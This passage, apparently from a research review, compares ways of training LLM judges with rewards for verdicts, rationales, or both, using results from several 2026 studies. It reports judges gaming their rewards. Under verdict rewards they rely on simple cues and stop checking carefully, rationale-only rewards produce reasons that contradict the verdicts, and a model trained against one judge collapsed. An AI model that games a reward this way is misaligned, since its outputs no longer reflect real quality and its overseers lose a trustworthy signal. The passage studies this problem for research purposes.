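The verdict reward made the 14B judge's verdicts slightly more accurate but its rationales clearly worse. The share of its correct verdicts that failed the rationale check rose by 7 to 9 points. For the 8B judge, that share changed by about 2 points or less. On RewardBench 2, the 8B judge gave both a correct verdict and an acceptable rationale on 66.1 percent of pairs, up from 62.4 percent, because its accuracy rose so much. The evidence that verdict rewards damage rationales therefore comes mainly from the 14B judge.

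Checking the rationale improved the rationales at both sizes but hardly changed accuracy, apart from a gain of 3.9 points for the 14B judge on RewardBench 2. The improvement in rationales is partly to be expected, since Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing and also graded the tests. A judge that gave good reasons missing from Gemini's references would fail the check.

The results for published judges fit those of Liu and colleagues. On HelpSteer3, 33 percent of the correct verdicts from the Qwen-based 32B RM-R1 judge failed the check, compared with 51 percent for the DeepSeek-based one. The two have similar accuracy, but only the Qwen-based judge was trained before RL to imitate rationales written by Claude and o3. Their base models and prompts also differ, so distillation may not fully explain the gap.

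### Human reasons as the reference

Wang and colleagues, who gave the o3 example, used human reasons instead. They had GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into separate reasons, such as "Response A exceeds the limit". The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict, and another model pairs them one to one with the human reasons. The rationale reward is average precision. For each matched reason, it takes the share of the judge's reasons up to and including that one that have matches. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons.

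Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge matches two. If the matches are first and third on its list, the reward is $(1/1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. If they are fourth and fifth, it is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 \approx 0.16$. The judge therefore gets a higher reward for listing the important reasons first. Wang and colleagues multiply this reward by the verdict reward, so the total is zero if the verdict is wrong or no reason matches.

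They trained judges by GRPO with this reward and with the verdict reward alone, using the same pipeline.

| Measure | Untrained | Verdict reward | Verdict × rationale reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | – | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B judge | – | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | – | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B judge | – | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Human reasons matched, HelpSteer3 (%) | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
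| Human reasons matched, creative writing (%) | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |

With the verdict reward, the share of human reasons that the judge found fell by 4 points on HelpSteer3 and by 7 on creative writing labelled by other annotators. With the combined reward, it rose by 12 points on HelpSteer3 but only about 1 on creative writing, so most of what the judge learned about human reasons was specific to the training data.

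Wang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to check each reason for particular faults. The share of reasons that praise one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18 percent to 62 percent under the verdict reward and fell to almost zero under the combined reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge trained on the verdict reward stopped checking carefully because relying on simpler cues earned nearly the same reward. Consistent with this, the two judges' verdict rewards stayed almost equal throughout training while their rationale rewards diverged.

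Unlike in Lai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on outside benchmarks rose too, by 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and 6 to 9 on JudgeBench. Better reasoning could explain these gains, but so could the extra information in the training data, where each pair came with several human reasons as well as a label. Another possible factor is that the rationale reward, like JudgeLRM's score-based reward, still gives a signal when all the verdicts in a group are right.

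Rewarding the rationale alone failed because the judge learned to write reasons that matched but then gave verdicts that contradicted them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a related problem outside judging, where RL on final answers raised accuracy without making the reasoning more faithful. SFT on a small set of expert reasoning and extra rewards for the reasoning each helped.

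### When a verdict reward improved the rationales

These reward comparisons show that a verdict reward can make rationales worse than an untrained model's. They don't show that SFT would do better, because none of them includes a judge trained by SFT on the same reference reasons. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for a judge of speech, and RL did better.

The judge takes an English recording and two Japanese versions as input, picks the better version and explains the choice. It was trained from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, first with SFT on about 8,000 judgments written by Gemini-3.1-Pro, then with RL that rewarded only the verdicts, both overall and on aspects such as emotion and timing. RL raised overall accuracy from 69.5 to 71.8 percent, averaged over three runs. When RL rewarded only the overall verdict, accuracy was 69.4 percent.

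Listeners then compared the two judges' rationales in cases where both gave the same overall verdict. In 11 of 28 judgments they found the RL judge's rationale better supported by what they could hear, in one they preferred the SFT judge's, and in 16 they saw no meaningful difference. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.006, although 28 judgments are few and some may concern the same recordings.

Huo and colleagues argue that SFT trains the judge to copy errors in the teacher's rationales, while a verdict reward never uses those rationales as ground truth. This is a good argument when the teacher is unreliable, and they had found unsupported claims about the audio in Gemini's rationales. The reward on separate aspects may also have helped, since a judge is less likely to guess several verdicts correctly than one. But although the judge's explanations improved, its score on the aspects themselves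 fell from 52.4 to 47.6.

Human preference for a rationale is also an imperfect measure. In another comparison from the same study, listeners more often preferred the longer, more detailed rationales of a judge distilled from a larger model. They did so mainly when a verdict on an individual aspect was wrong or both judges had picked the wrong winner.

### Checking rationales without a reference

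Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that a valid rationale can differ from a reference, and a bad one can resemble it. Their method, DeCert, breaks a rationale into claims and scores three things from 0 to 1: whether the evidence supports the claims, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they imply the verdict. The overall score is the geometric mean, which a single low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

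DeCert uses SFT followed by DPO, without online RL. For each preference pair, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments from GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. If the verdicts differed, DPO contrasted the best judgment with the worst, and a right verdict always ranked above a wrong one. If all eight were right, it contrasted the best rationale with the worst. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs came from these unanimous groups, which a verdict reward can't use.

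| Training signal | Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 63.3 | 39.1 | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Verdicts and rationale quality | 67.0 | 42.6 | 76.2 | 52.0 |

JudgeBench scores are position-consistent accuracy. All the differences are gains, of 2.7 to 3.7 points, but those on JudgeBench are small given the benchmark's size. The verdict-only judges also presumably trained on fewer DPO pairs. After training, the rationales matched human reasons more often, raising the average-precision score on HelpSteer3 from 0.21 to 0.26, even though DeCert did not use those reasons in training.

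Models may be poor at checking rationales without a human critique for comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques and found that gpt-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49 percent of the time by itself and 86 percent of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. Gemini-2.5-Pro improved from 73 to 92 percent. DeCert's smaller, more specific checks may be easier, but nobody has tested them on the same critiques.

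Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point. Llama's rationales reflected the change 64.5 percent of the time before DeCert and 88.9 percent after. For Qwen, the rate rose from 87.2 to 93.4 percent. This shows that the rationales depend on the responses, but, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish that they describe how the model reached its verdict.

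### Is accuracy all that a reward signal needs?

A developer who uses a judge to train another model usually keeps the verdict and discards the rationale. Two judges that give the same verdict on every input would therefore train identical models, however bad one judge's reasons were. On this view, checking rationales matters only if it leads to better verdicts, and measuring the verdicts is simpler.

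Lai and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B against different judges and correlating its later performance with each judge's scores. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the share of pairs on which the judge gave both a right verdict and an acceptable rationale. The first figure depends heavily on RRM-32B, an RL-trained judge that had ordinary accuracy (74.7 percent) but failed the rationale check on 59 percent of its correct verdicts. The model trained against it collapsed. Among the six other judges whose results Lai and colleagues list, the correlations are 0.81 and 0.90. On RewardBench 2 they are 0.66 and 0.81, and on PPE 0.65 and 0.92.

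Accuracy is therefore a better guide than the published 0.37 suggests. The rationale check still adds something, though six judges are too few to say how much. RRM-32B is more instructive because the collapse couldn't be predicted from its accuracy. Likewise, the 14B judge with rubrics in the gold-judge study had the best agreement but failed when models trained against it. Verdict accuracy may well be enough for a reward signal, but the judge has to be accurate on the responses that a model learns to write for it, and a fixed benchmark doesn't contain those.
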